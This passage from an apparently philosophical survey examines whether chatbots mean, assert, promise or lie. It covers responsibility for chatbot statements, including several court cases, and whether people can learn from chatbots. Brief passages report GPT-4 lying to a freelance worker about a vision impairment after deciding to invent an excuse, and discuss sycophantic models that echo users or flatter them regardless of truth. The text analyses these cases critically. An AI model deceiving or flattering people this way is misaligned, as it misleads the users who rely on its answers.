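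Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about photocopies but not about models. They imagine a language with the same sentences as English but different meanings. A model trained on it would produce exactly the same output, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier isn't sensitive to meaning either, and its copies would mean whatever the originals meant in that language. The relevant difference is that a photocopier keeps the words in order, while a model rearranges them. The two sides disagree about whether the rearranged words keep their meanings.

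Names that nobody has used before are a harder case for the library view. Stone and Stojnić report that Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and describe that person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald argue that accounting for such names makes the library view so complicated that it may be simpler to suppose that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They take this as evidence that models do have them, at least for anyone who gives interpretivism some credence.

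Stone and Stojnić reply that a friend who misremembered the facts might play the same game and produce the same description while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras. They think the text would still be about Robespierre. This weakens the argument, since it suggests that the description determines whom the name refers to. The friend did at least intend to name a real person, but the user's instructions to GPT-4 had already made clear that the new name should stand for one.

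### Which picture should the teacher draw?

The theories differ most over a sentence with no helpful context. Suppose a language teacher asks a chatbot for a short English sentence, which she wants to illustrate, and it writes "There is a bat in the attic". Suppose also that researchers find that the network was representing the animal when it produced "bat". The teacher then switches to another model and asks for a second sentence, and it writes "Its handle is cracked".

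| Theory | What "bat" means in the first sentence |
|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nothing, though the teacher can give it whichever meaning suits her |
| Mallory | Literally nothing, but in her game it means whatever the game has her imagine |
| Stone and Stojnić | The animal, because the network selected that word |
| Koch | Unclear, since people used "bat" for both things in the training text |
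| Green | Perhaps neither in particular, if the context doesn't settle it |
| Grindrod, if later sentences count | The piece of sports equipment |

Looking inside the network can't tell us which theory is right, because the theories differ on whether what is inside matters. It matters most for Stone and Stojnić, who would find it hard to say which word the network had produced if it had represented neither the animal nor the sports equipment. Green's answer would not change, and it is less strange than it sounds, since people sometimes say ambiguous things without realising it.

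If the teacher had asked which mammals can fly, all of these theorists would tell her to draw the animal. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that the chatbot's answer was not strictly false if it had told her that no mammal can fly.

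## Can a model assert, promise or lie, and who answers for its words?

A person can say something meaningful without asserting it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give the example of someone who tests a microphone by saying that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad. The sentence is true, and she may well believe it, but she has not told anyone anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* makes a similar point about parts of sentences. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not claimed that it is raining. So a chatbot's sentences could have their ordinary meanings, as Stone and Stojnić believe, without the chatbot asserting any of them.

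Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when the last train to York leaves, and it answers "The last train to York leaves at 11.40 pm". The train leaves at 11.10, so he misses it and spends the night in a hotel. Whether the chatbot made a false assertion depends on what asserting requires. Philosophers have explained assertion in terms of the speaker's intentions, what she becomes committed to, and the rules that apply to her.

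### What turns a sentence into an assertion

Grice's account of meaning becomes a definition of assertion if the intended response is a belief in what the speaker says. On this definition, the chatbot asserted that the train leaves at 11.40 only if it intended the traveller to believe this, partly because he recognised that intention. A defender of machine assertion can reply that this is too strict even for people. Someone who stonewalls, repeating a denial without any hope of convincing anyone, is still asserting it. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish require only that the speaker intend the hearer to take her words as a reason to think that she believes them and wants him to believe them too. This looser requirement probably covers the stonewaller, but it does little for the case for chatbot assertion, since it still requires an intention about the hearer's mind.

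Other accounts define assertion by the speaker's commitment instead of her intention. For the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, someone who asserts a falsehood is liable to penalties unless she has a good excuse. For Robert Brandom, she must defend her claim against reasonable challenges or withdraw it. The chatbot does fairly well by Brandom's standard, at least outwardly. If the traveller objects that the station's website gives 11.10, a current chatbot can look up the timetable and either defend its answer or take it back. But defending an answer when asked is different from being obliged to defend it. The chatbot does badly by Peirce's standard because it faces no penalty for saying something false.

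Committing oneself to a claim may not be enough to assert it. In Peter Pagin's counterexample, a speaker declares that she hereby commits herself to the claim that black swans exist. She seems to have committed herself to the claim without asserting it, though some philosophers reply that she has asserted it.

Timothy Williamson defines assertion by a rule of the form "One must: assert p only if p has C". In Williamson's version, the speaker must know p. Others say that p must be true, or that the speaker must believe it or be justified in believing it. If the chatbot took 11.40 from the official timetable and the railway had changed the time an hour earlier, the answer breaks the rules that require truth or knowledge, but not the one that requires justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in recent experiments most people thought it permissible to assert something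 false on good evidence. Earlier experiments, which asked what the speaker "should" say, suggested the opposite.

A speaker who breaks one of these rules has still made an assertion, so choosing between the rules doesn't settle whether the chatbot made one. That depends on whether the rules apply to the chatbot at all. A cat that nudges a bishop along a diagonal hasn't made a chess move, even though the rules allow a bishop to move that way.

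Knowing the rules of assertion doesn't bind a model to them either, just as spectators who know the rules of chess aren't bound by them. Zheng and colleagues found that models predict speakers will follow the belief rule. When a speaker had evidence that something was true but believed it was false, the models predicted she would say it was false. This is evidence that models have learned a rule of assertion, but it doesn't show whether anyone can hold them to it.

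### Having something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that their purpose is to be true or informative, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Networks trained only to continue text lack the descriptive function, because the purpose of their outputs is at most to be statistically likely. Models that developers have also trained to be correct, or to stick to their sources, may have it, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction these models either.

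The sanction Butlin and Viebahn have in mind is a loss of credibility. This sanction works only if people keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. The traveller can decide to trust the chatbot less, and developers can use complaints like his to retrain it. To show that this is not enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its users' loss of confidence, but it would be strange to say that they had punished it, or that it asserts the temperature. Butlin and Viebahn think that losing credibility could be bad for a system only if it had interests, which would probably require consciousness or caring about something. They saw little reason to attribute either to the chatbots they discussed,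 Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow.

A defender could object to the demand for interests. Weiner (2020), in *A Credibility-Backed Norm for Testimony*, describes the sanction as losing the power to make people believe things by telling them. A chatbot can lose this power whether or not it minds. But the thermometer can lose it too, so this reply implies that the thermometer can also be sanctioned.

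The defender has a better reply for agents than for LaMDA and Sparrow, which did not carry out tasks such as booking a hotel room. If a hotel clerk stops believing an agent's emails, the agent won't get the room it is trying to book. Anyone who accepts the interpretivist case that the agent wants the room therefore has some reason to say that losing credibility is bad for it.

Williams and Bayne think the thermometer lacks more than interests. It can't defend or explain its readings, or switch between informing people, asking questions and telling stories. Chatbots can do all of this to some degree, and there is some evidence that they have internal states resembling beliefs. In two LLaMA models, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity that tracked whether a statement in the input was true. When they changed this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true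 ones as false.

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots make proto-assertions, but they stop short of concluding that chatbots assert. Their example of a proto-assertion is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when somebody asks what she did today. She is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo, but she may only partly understand her words and has little idea of a reputation for honesty. Chatbots' strengths and gaps differ from a toddler's. On this view, the answer about the train was a proto-assertion.

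Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, since a bet, for instance, has either been made or not. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever instead predict that current theories of assertion will turn out to be too centred on human beings, and that a better theory could include machines. They do not offer such a theory, partly because one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category.

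Williams and Bayne seem right that the relevant abilities come in degrees, but their view is less helpful to the traveller, who wants to know whether he has a complaint against anyone. A toddler who says "zoo!" after a trip to the park may have some of these abilities, but nobody holds her responsible for what she says.

### Respect for the hearer

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) gives a moral reason for thinking that current models can't assert. When an assertion goes as it should, the speaker takes the hearer's purpose into account and tries to get things right for him, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. Because conversation is a joint activity, someone who receives this respect without returning it takes advantage of his partner. It would be wrong, for example, to walk away while a friend was answering your question, but a user who closes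 the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it no apology. Almotahari infers that chatbots have no discursive respect for us, since if they did, we would owe them the same.

This inference is doubtful. Almotahari defines respect as a disposition to give something proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A system could have that disposition even if it could not be hurt or wronged. It would then respect us without our owing it anything. Almotahari would answer that an attitude we have no duty to return does not play the role that respect plays between people. But then what chatbots lack is a kind of vulnerability, and it isn't clear why a speaker must be vulnerable to tell somebody the time of a train.

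Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller offer defenders another reply. They ask why a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker is not an assertion if the same announcement by an employee is, since both serve the same purpose and passengers learn from both in the same way. Almotahari argues that passengers learn from them differently, because the employee is trying to get things right for them and the computer is not.

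The disagreement is partly about what "assertion" means. Almotahari reserves the word for one way of passing on knowledge. He accepts that very young children make assertions in the everyday sense, although they can't cooperate as adults do. A chatbot might also make assertions in that everyday sense.

### Promises, orders and offers

A promise commits the speaker to making something happen, whereas an assertion commits her only to something being true. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines a household assistant that gets the time of a film wrong and replies "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." The assistant can't keep this promise if nothing from the conversation affects later ones. An agent that writes "I will email you when the hotel replies" has a better chance of keeping its word because its software can wait for the reply and then send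 the email, but that ability doesn't by itself mean the agent owes the user an email.

Promises are also hard to fit into Williams and Bayne's scheme of degrees. A speaker can weaken an assertion by adding "maybe", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "I promise that maybe I will do it" is not a genuine promise.

In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens starts with the person who receives the message. Someone who gets a job offer by email can no longer be confident that a person wrote it, so if an offer requires a speaker's intention, she can't be confident that she has received one. Cousens would rather give up the requirement, and suggests that an utterance has its force because of what it adds to the conversational score, a running record of what the participants have said and may take for granted. This protects people who rely on email, but people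 may also turn out to make promises they did not intend, and somebody still has to keep the promises that models make.

### Lies and bullshit

The answer about the train was false, but that does not make it a lie. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) follows the usual view that a liar speaks dishonestly and intends to deceive. Someone who passes on the wrong time in good faith is honest, though she may have a duty to retract it once she discovers the mistake. A chatbot will often retract an answer when the user corrects it, but an ordinary one cannot reach the traveller once he has closed the conversation.

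Lying has to require intent, or we could not tell a liar from someone who had misread a timetable. GPT-4's message to the freelance worker about having a vision impairment is a much better candidate for a lie than the answer about the train, because the model had first written that it should make up an excuse. If lying also requires asserting something, Butlin and Viebahn's view has the odd result that GPT-4 may have deceived the worker on purpose without being able to lie to him.

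Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that ChatGPT's false claims are bullshit, rather than lies or "hallucinations", the usual word for such errors. They take the term "bullshit" from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a passage quoted in a post on the blog Language Log, also called *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them. A bullshitter need not do either, and may even say something true, but he tries to mislead people about what he is up to.

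Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft from hard bullshit. Soft bullshit is anything produced without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive people about what one is doing, as when a student writes about a novel while pretending to have read it. Humphries says in a recording, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, that the difference depends on intentions. So the answer about the train could be soft bullshit even if the chatbot intends nothing, but it is hard bullshit only if someone or something is trying to pass it off as an honest attempt to get the time right.

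A network trained only to continue text can fairly be called indifferent to truth. That description fits less clearly when developers have rewarded the model for correct answers. Marks and Tegmark's experiment also suggests that a model's representation of what is true can affect what it writes.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) blames training on people's ratings for claims such as "The meeting is at 3 PM" from a model without access to a calendar. It says this training rewards politeness to users regardless of truth. Despite the title, such a claim is closer to bullshit than to lying. This criticism is more useful than an accusation of lying because it identifies something developers can change. For instance, they could reward a model for admitting that it can't see the calendar.

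Almotahari thinks that calling chatbots bullshitters may be too charitable. A human bullshitter knows that people ought to assert only what is true, and is at fault for ignoring this. Almotahari doubts that a model understands it at all. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also objects to applying Frankfurt's partly moral category to language models. Both objections apply mainly to the hard version, since soft bullshit doesn't require anybody to be at fault. But the soft version is a weak criticism, because it would also cover sentences that a program assembled at random. It also doesn't fit everything chatbots write. An apology, the subject of *beyond bullshit*, can be hollow because nobody regrets anything, even if every statement in it is true.

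### Speaking for somebody else

The traveller may care less about what the chatbot did than about who will pay for his hotel. Proxy speech is speech produced on behalf of a person or organisation that answers for it. Williams and Bayne retell an example from Philip Nickel (2013), in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. Nickel thought it absurd to hold a computer to an assertion or a promise, and concluded that responsibility for its words lies with people, companies or nobody. Green and Michel assign responsibility to the people and corporations behind the system. One of their examples is a police department whose software issues traffic fines.

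This works well for a form letter. Somebody at a bank writes the sentences, the bank approves them, and a computer fills in the names. The police department also takes responsibility for any fines its software issues. But nobody at the company that made the traveller's chatbot chose the sentence about the train, and the company probably warned him that answers could be wrong. Williams and Bayne conclude that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear person or organisation to be a proxy for.

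Butlin and Viebahn see a difficulty with treating a chatbot as a proxy, even where there is someone for it to speak for. A proxy who reads out a script asserts nothing herself, but a chatbot does more than read out a script. A press officer who chooses her own words does make assertions, about what her employer thinks. If a chatbot is like the press officer, we still have to ask whether it can assert.

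Löhr argues that proxy speech therefore leaves a gap in responsibility. Suppose Amazon sells an assistant that learns from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon owes him an apology. But if it tells him that the sun is shining when it isn't, Löhr thinks the owner can't reasonably blame Amazon, which told him that the device would make mistakes while it learned. The owner can't reasonably blame the engineers either, because they had no control over the sentence. Yet people who are told something false normally have a right to complain to whoever told them. Löhr thinks we must either widen our idea of responsibility to include some chatbots or accept that chatbots do not really speak. He prefers to widen it.

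The gap looks smaller if we consider the company's choices. Amazon could not have predicted the remark about the sun, but it could have predicted that the device would say false things, and it sold the device anyway. Employers also often answer for what their employees say, though they can't predict the exact sentences. A company can therefore be answerable for a chatbot's mistakes without having asserted any of them. This does not restore the personal relationship that concerns Löhr, in which whoever misinformed you owes you an apology. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) warn against closing the gap by holding individuals responsible for claims they never asserted.

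In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) instead proposes limiting what machines may say when the stakes are high. A system could answer yes or no only if it could present grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined". To say whether a cabinet secretary was seriously corrupt, it would have to show its evidence and its standard, such as a threshold of $500,000, so that citizens could dispute either. The institutions that set the threshold would still have to defend it. Human speakers can normally give reasons for a claim and be blamed if it is wrong, whereas Jülich's certificate provides only the reasons.

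### In court

Courts have had to decide who is liable for a chatbot's statements without first settling on a theory of assertion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by a tribunal in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that position, treated the chatbot as part of the website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

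The decision fits the idea of proxy speech, since the airline used the chatbot to answer its customers. But the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not have to decide whether anyone had asserted or promised anything. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

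In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia ruled the other way about a general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzling money. The judge found for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had given so many warnings about errors that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had not believed it, and the judge also found no negligence and no harm to compensate.

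Later that year, a court in Hamburg was stricter with xAI, whose chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. The court issued an injunction and held xAI responsible for the statement as its own. Grok had posted publicly from its own account, whereas ChatGPT had answered one person in private.

The US case *Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the characters. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

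The judge did not rule out that the output was speech, and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right seems to apply only if the output is speech, so relying on it doesn't avoid the question. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

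## Can one learn from a source that intends nothing?

A week after missing his train, the traveller asks the chatbot again when the last train to York leaves. This time it correctly answers 11.10 pm, and he catches the train. Most people would say he learned the time from the chatbot. But some philosophers think a speaker who tells us something gives us a special reason to believe it, because she intends to give us her word. If the chatbot intends nothing, the traveller lacked that reason, and his belief needs other support to count as knowledge.

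### Taking somebody's word

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for learning something by being told it. Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that testimony differs from ordinary evidence because the speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, illustrates the difference with a man who gets up to fetch another beer. His walking to the fridge is evidence that there is beer in it. If he tells a guest there is beer in the fridge, he also takes responsibility for what the guest comes to believe, and the guest can complain if there is none.

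On a similar account, a speaker who tells someone something invites him to trust her. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) describes a woman who sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him that it is noon. He slights her if he doesn't think this gives him any reason to believe that it is noon. He would not necessarily slight her if he had only overheard her telling somebody else. He also would not slight her if he doubted only her watch because he had seen her bang it against a lamp-post.

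Hinchman adapts Grice's definition to explain this. On his account, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer that p if she asserts p intending him to become entitled to believe it by recognising that very intention, and he does recognise it. Other evidence can still outweigh the entitlement. Grice's speaker aims to make the hearer believe something, whereas Hinchman's aims to give him a right to believe it, which he can decline.

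On this assurance view, the traveller can't get that entitlement from a chatbot that intends nothing, because there is no intention for him to recognise. If he believes the answer only because he thinks the chatbot has given him its word, he is relying on an assurance it never gave. He also doesn't slight anyone if he refuses to believe the answer.

One objection is that the speaker's assurance seems not to give the hearer a better reason to believe what is said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* retells a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn secretly listens. Your friend has assured only you, but if you and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging what people say, your belief seems no better supported than hers.

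Moran can accept this, because he thinks people who overhear a remark get the same reason to believe it as the person it was meant for. Graham compares the right to complain with a speed limit. Only the police can enforce the limit, but because they can, every driver can expect other drivers to keep roughly to it. Similarly, anyone who knows that a speaker will have to answer for her claim if it is false has some reason to think she can back it up.

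If assurance works that way, a source without intentions could provide something similar. An airline that has to pay when its chatbot misquotes a fare has a reason to make the chatbot accurate. A customer who knows this has a reason to believe the chatbot's answer, even though nobody at the airline intended to tell the customer anything in particular. Hinchman's version is harder to apply to chatbots because it depends on what the speaker intends for the particular hearer. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also seems to exclude young children, who learn from their parents long before they can represent such layered intentions.

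### Speech as evidence

On the evidential view, what people say is evidence, like a footprint or a thermometer reading. In the simplest version of the view, a speaker's words are evidence of what she believes, and her belief is evidence of how things are. Moran objects that we normally distrust evidence produced on purpose. A detective who learns that someone left a cigarette butt in an ashtray to make him believe something will stop relying on it. People choose their words to influence what others believe, so if words were only evidence, we should distrust them too.

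Graham replies that deliberately produced evidence can still be good evidence, depending on why somebody produced it. For example, a hiker might walk through deep snow so that the people behind her can follow her tracks, and those tracks are good evidence of the route. Nobody plants a chatbot's answer for the traveller to find, but he can similarly ask what kinds of answers its training favoured. If it favoured answers that people like, he has some reason to discount an answer that he likes.

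Philosophers also disagree about how much a hearer needs to know about a source before believing it. Reductionists say he needs positive reasons to think the source reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Their opponents say he may believe what people tell him unless he has a reason not to. This second view fits how we treat a stranger in a foreign city who says our hotel is three blocks away. But suppose aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. It would be odd to believe it, even though we have no particular reason to doubt it.

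The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid defended a general right to believe what people say. He argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Neither point applies easily to a chatbot, because its habits come from training and its errors can look just like its correct answers. The traveller therefore seems to need positive reasons to believe it. He can have such reasons, because he knows far more about chatbots than anyone knows about the aliens. For example, he may have checked the chatbot's earlier answers against the station's departure board.

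Reliabilists judge a belief by whether the processes that led to it usually lead to true beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an optometrist warns a woman that eye drops will make her sight unreliable for hours. She ignores the warning, sees a puppy in a field and phones a friend to say so. In fact the drops have worn off and her eyes are working well. She ought to doubt what she saw, but her friend, who knows nothing about the drops, seems to have a good reason to believe there was a puppy. If so, a hearer can get a better-supported belief from a speaker than the speaker has herself. This makes it less surprising that a hearer might learn from a source that has no beliefs at all.

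A true answer isn't always enough for knowledge. In a case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, Fred, who is normally truthful, makes up a story that Barney has been at a conference all day. The story happens to be true, and Wilma believes it, but she doesn't seem to know where Barney was. The traveller is in the same position if the chatbot had no access to a timetable and produced a plausible time that happened to be right. If it had copied the time correctly from the official timetable, he could know when the train left. This difference doesn't depend on whether the chatbot intended to inform him.

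### Instruments that answer in sentences

If reliability is what matters, a chatbot may be an instrument, like a thermometer. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whom Mallory quotes, describes an instrument's readings as its answers to questions, and calls the instrument reliable if it would tend to answer them correctly. This explains why we can learn from a pocket calculator but not from a Ouija board. Neither intends anything, but only the calculator's output depends on the right answer.

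A thermometer measures only temperature, and its maker can test it over the range in which people will use it. A chatbot answers questions about trains, tax and medieval poetry, and may be much better at some than at others, so it is not very useful to ask whether it is reliable in general. The same is true of people, who usually know more about their own taste in music than about politics. Mallory doubts that there can be one theory of learning from chatbots, because so much depends on the data behind a system, how far processing distorts that data, and whether the system favours true sentences over false ones.

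The instrument view also helps Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who consider chatbots' output meaningless and so have to explain how people gain knowledge from it. They answer that readers who pretend the output has a meaning do best to choose the meaning most likely to benefit them, for instance by giving them true beliefs. On this account the output is not testimony, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how readers gain knowledge from it.

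Choosing a helpful interpretation can't be the whole explanation. A reader who always picked the interpretation that made a sentence true given what she already believed would never discover that she was wrong. To learn, she also needs the sentences to be mostly true when she reads them in the ordinary way. Similarly, a thermometer's "20" is a good guide to the temperature only if she doesn't mistake Celsius for Fahrenheit. If a chatbot's sentences are usually true on their ordinary reading, a person can learn from them even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that this reading is a pretence.

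Hattiangadi and Schoubye also ask whether a person who wrongly thinks that the chatbot is asserting something still has good reason to believe its output. The answer probably depends on what his reason was. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker considers someone who hears a train announcement and then finds out that an automated system produced it. She calls such announcements fake testimony but thinks the discovery need not undermine the hearer's basis for believing them. Likewise, a traveller who relies on the chatbot because it has been right before still has that reason after he learns that it asserts nothing, but he would lose his reason if it was only that somebody had given him their word.

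### Should "testimony" include machines?

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, thinks that chatbots fit neither the usual idea of testimony nor the idea of an instrument. Philosophers usually require someone who gives testimony to have intentions, to be open to judgement as a rational and responsible person, and to be a proper object of trust. Freiman accepts that chatbots meet none of these requirements. But accounts of instruments deal with signs such as a needle on a dial, and people learn from chatbots through sentences. Freiman reports changing position on affirmative action after a conversation with ChatGPT about immigration.

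Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, in which a person gains knowledge of p from a chatbot if

1. its output states p or lets the person infer p,
2. an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved,
3. the person experiences this much as they would experience hearing p from a human, and
4. p is true.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads and a phone that reads a text message aloud, because a person composed the words. Dropping the demand for intentions has some precedent, since many philosophers allow that we can learn by testimony from a private diary, even though its author did not intend anyone to read it.

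The definition needs a further condition about reliability. Without one, the traveller would count as knowing the time of his train even if the chatbot had made it up and happened to be right. The third condition doesn't help, because the resemblance to a human speaker may make people readier to believe the output without making it more likely to be true. The proposal is more useful on responsibility for the output, which Freiman assigns to the people and institutions behind the system, but leaves open how to divide among them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* counts the proposal among several that adapt concepts made for people to AI.

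The more practical difficulty is deciding when to believe a chatbot. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the ways we judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Readers often take careful writing as a sign that the writer has been careful about the facts, but a chatbot can write equally well when it is wrong. A chatbot that has been reliable on one subject may not be reliable on another, and its company may replace the underlying model without changing the chatbot's name. Citations help readers who follow them up, but Jülich describes an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to check an answer.

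### How much is a "yes" worth?

Suppose the traveller vaguely remembers reading that the line to York will be closed on Sunday, and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that this is right. He asks a source, and it answers yes. How much this should raise his confidence depends on how often the source answers yes when such a claim is true and how often it does so when the claim is false.

Imagine a source that says yes to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims like the traveller's, 300 are true, and the source says yes to 270 of them. It also says yes to 70 of the 700 false ones. So 270 of its 340 yeses are correct, and after hearing one he should think the chance of a closure is about 0.79. This is Bayes' rule:

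P(closed | yes) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

A chatbot that tends to echo whatever the user seems to think might say yes to 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. If 300 of 1,000 claims are true, it gives 285 correct yeses and 420 incorrect ones, so a yes raises the chance that a claim is true only from 0.30 to about 0.40.

| | Says yes if true | Says yes if false | Chance of closure after a yes | Chance of closure after a no |
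|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source that follows the facts | 90% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Source that echoes the user | 95% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The echoing source confirms more true claims than the other source, so a user who remembers only the times it was right could easily think it the better one. Its agreement is weak evidence because it agrees so often when the user is wrong. But it rarely contradicts a user who is right, so its disagreement is almost as informative as the other source's. The traveller could also get a more useful answer by asking which days the line is open, without revealing what he suspects.

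Asking twice helps only if the second answer could have been different. If the more accurate source makes its mistakes independently each time, a second yes raises the chance that the answer is correct from 0.79 to about 0.97. If it just repeats its first answer, the chance stays at 0.79. Asking a second chatbot trained on much the same text probably falls between these cases.

These calculations don't include intentions. A courtier who flatters the king could have the same figures as the echoing chatbot, and his yes would then be equally good evidence. Intentions matter as evidence when they affect the figures. A friend who wants to inform you, and would be embarrassed to mislead you, is less likely to say yes when the answer is no, while a swindler may be more likely to. But a well-meaning friend who relies on gossip can still be less reliable about the trains than an automated departure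 board.

We can better judge a source without intentions if we know what its makers or its training selected for. Thermometer makers keep designs whose readings follow the temperature. Training on text favours what people tend to write, including their common mistakes, while training on ratings favours what raters like. Rewards for correct answers favour correctness, at least on questions similar to those in training. Jülich cites a study in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A system trained to please may still be accurate, for example because its raters checked the facts. We can therefore make a first estimate of the two figures from how developers trained a model, and a better one by testing it on questions with known answers.

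### Reliance and trust

People rely on thermometers, but many philosophers deny that people trust them. Annette Baier thought that trust, unlike reliance, leaves us open to betrayal. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular walks. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, similarly distinguishes predicting that someone will do something from expecting it of them. As Freiman reports, Karen Jones developed Baier's account and concluded that we cannot take an attitude of trust towards machinery.

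Katherine Hawley explained the difference between trust and reliance in terms of commitment. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. Kant had made no commitment to his neighbours, so they relied on him without trusting him. To distrust someone is to think that she has a commitment but not to rely on her to meet it. If chatbots can't have commitments, it is a mistake either to trust or to distrust them, though one can still decline to rely on them.

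On Hawley's account, a model can betray someone only if it can make commitments, and whether it can is as disputed as whether it can assert or promise. If an agent tells a user it will email her when a hotel replies and then does nothing, she may feel betrayed, but that feeling is justified only if the agent owed her the email. It is clearer that the company behind a model can betray people. If it advertises an assistant as accurate while knowingly training it to agree with people, it has betrayed the customers who believed the advertising.

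Some accounts of trust do extend to objects. *Caveat usor* (2023) describes one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether someone or something is doing its job. A climber can trust a rope this way, and a user can trust a chatbot. The paper warns against blindly trusting any AI system, however well designed. Blind trust is most dangerous when a source echoes its user, because a user who has stopped questioning it will not think to hide his own opinion or look for a second source.

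The difference between trust and reliance also affects how much an apology matters. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz say that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, and doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can do this. A clerk who apologises for giving the wrong train time will probably check more carefully next time, so her apology gives the traveller some reason to rely on her again. A chatbot's apology gives no such reason if, like the household assistant's promise to be more careful, it has no effect on later conversations.

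## What does this change about trusting medical advice from a chatbot?

By 2024, about one in six American adults asked a chatbot about their health at least once a month, according to surveys that Bean, Payne and colleagues cite in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). A doctor who gives advice has a communicative intention and a chatbot may not, but if the advice is the same, it isn't obvious that a patient should care about this difference.

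Suppose a student with a sudden, violent headache phones a doctor, who tells him to go to hospital at once. He will probably assume that she believes what she says, has considered his particular headache, would notice if he misunderstood her, and will be held responsible if the advice is wrong. A communicative intention guarantees none of this. A quack who sells useless pills also wants his customers to recognise that he is telling them something. The doctor's sincerity and care come from her other aims and her training, and her liability comes from the law. A chatbot without communicative intentions might therefore provide some of the same benefits by other means.

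The student can come to harm because the advice is wrong, which is a failure of accuracy. He can also come to harm because he left out an important symptom or didn't understand the reply, which is a failure of communication. If nobody has to answer for the harm, that is a failure of accountability, and it can remain after engineers fix the other two.

### Sincerity

A sincere doctor says what she believes, which protects the student from deception but not from her mistakes. He can't inspect her beliefs, so he has to judge her partly by how she talks. When advice is written, the way it is phrased is a poor guide to its accuracy.

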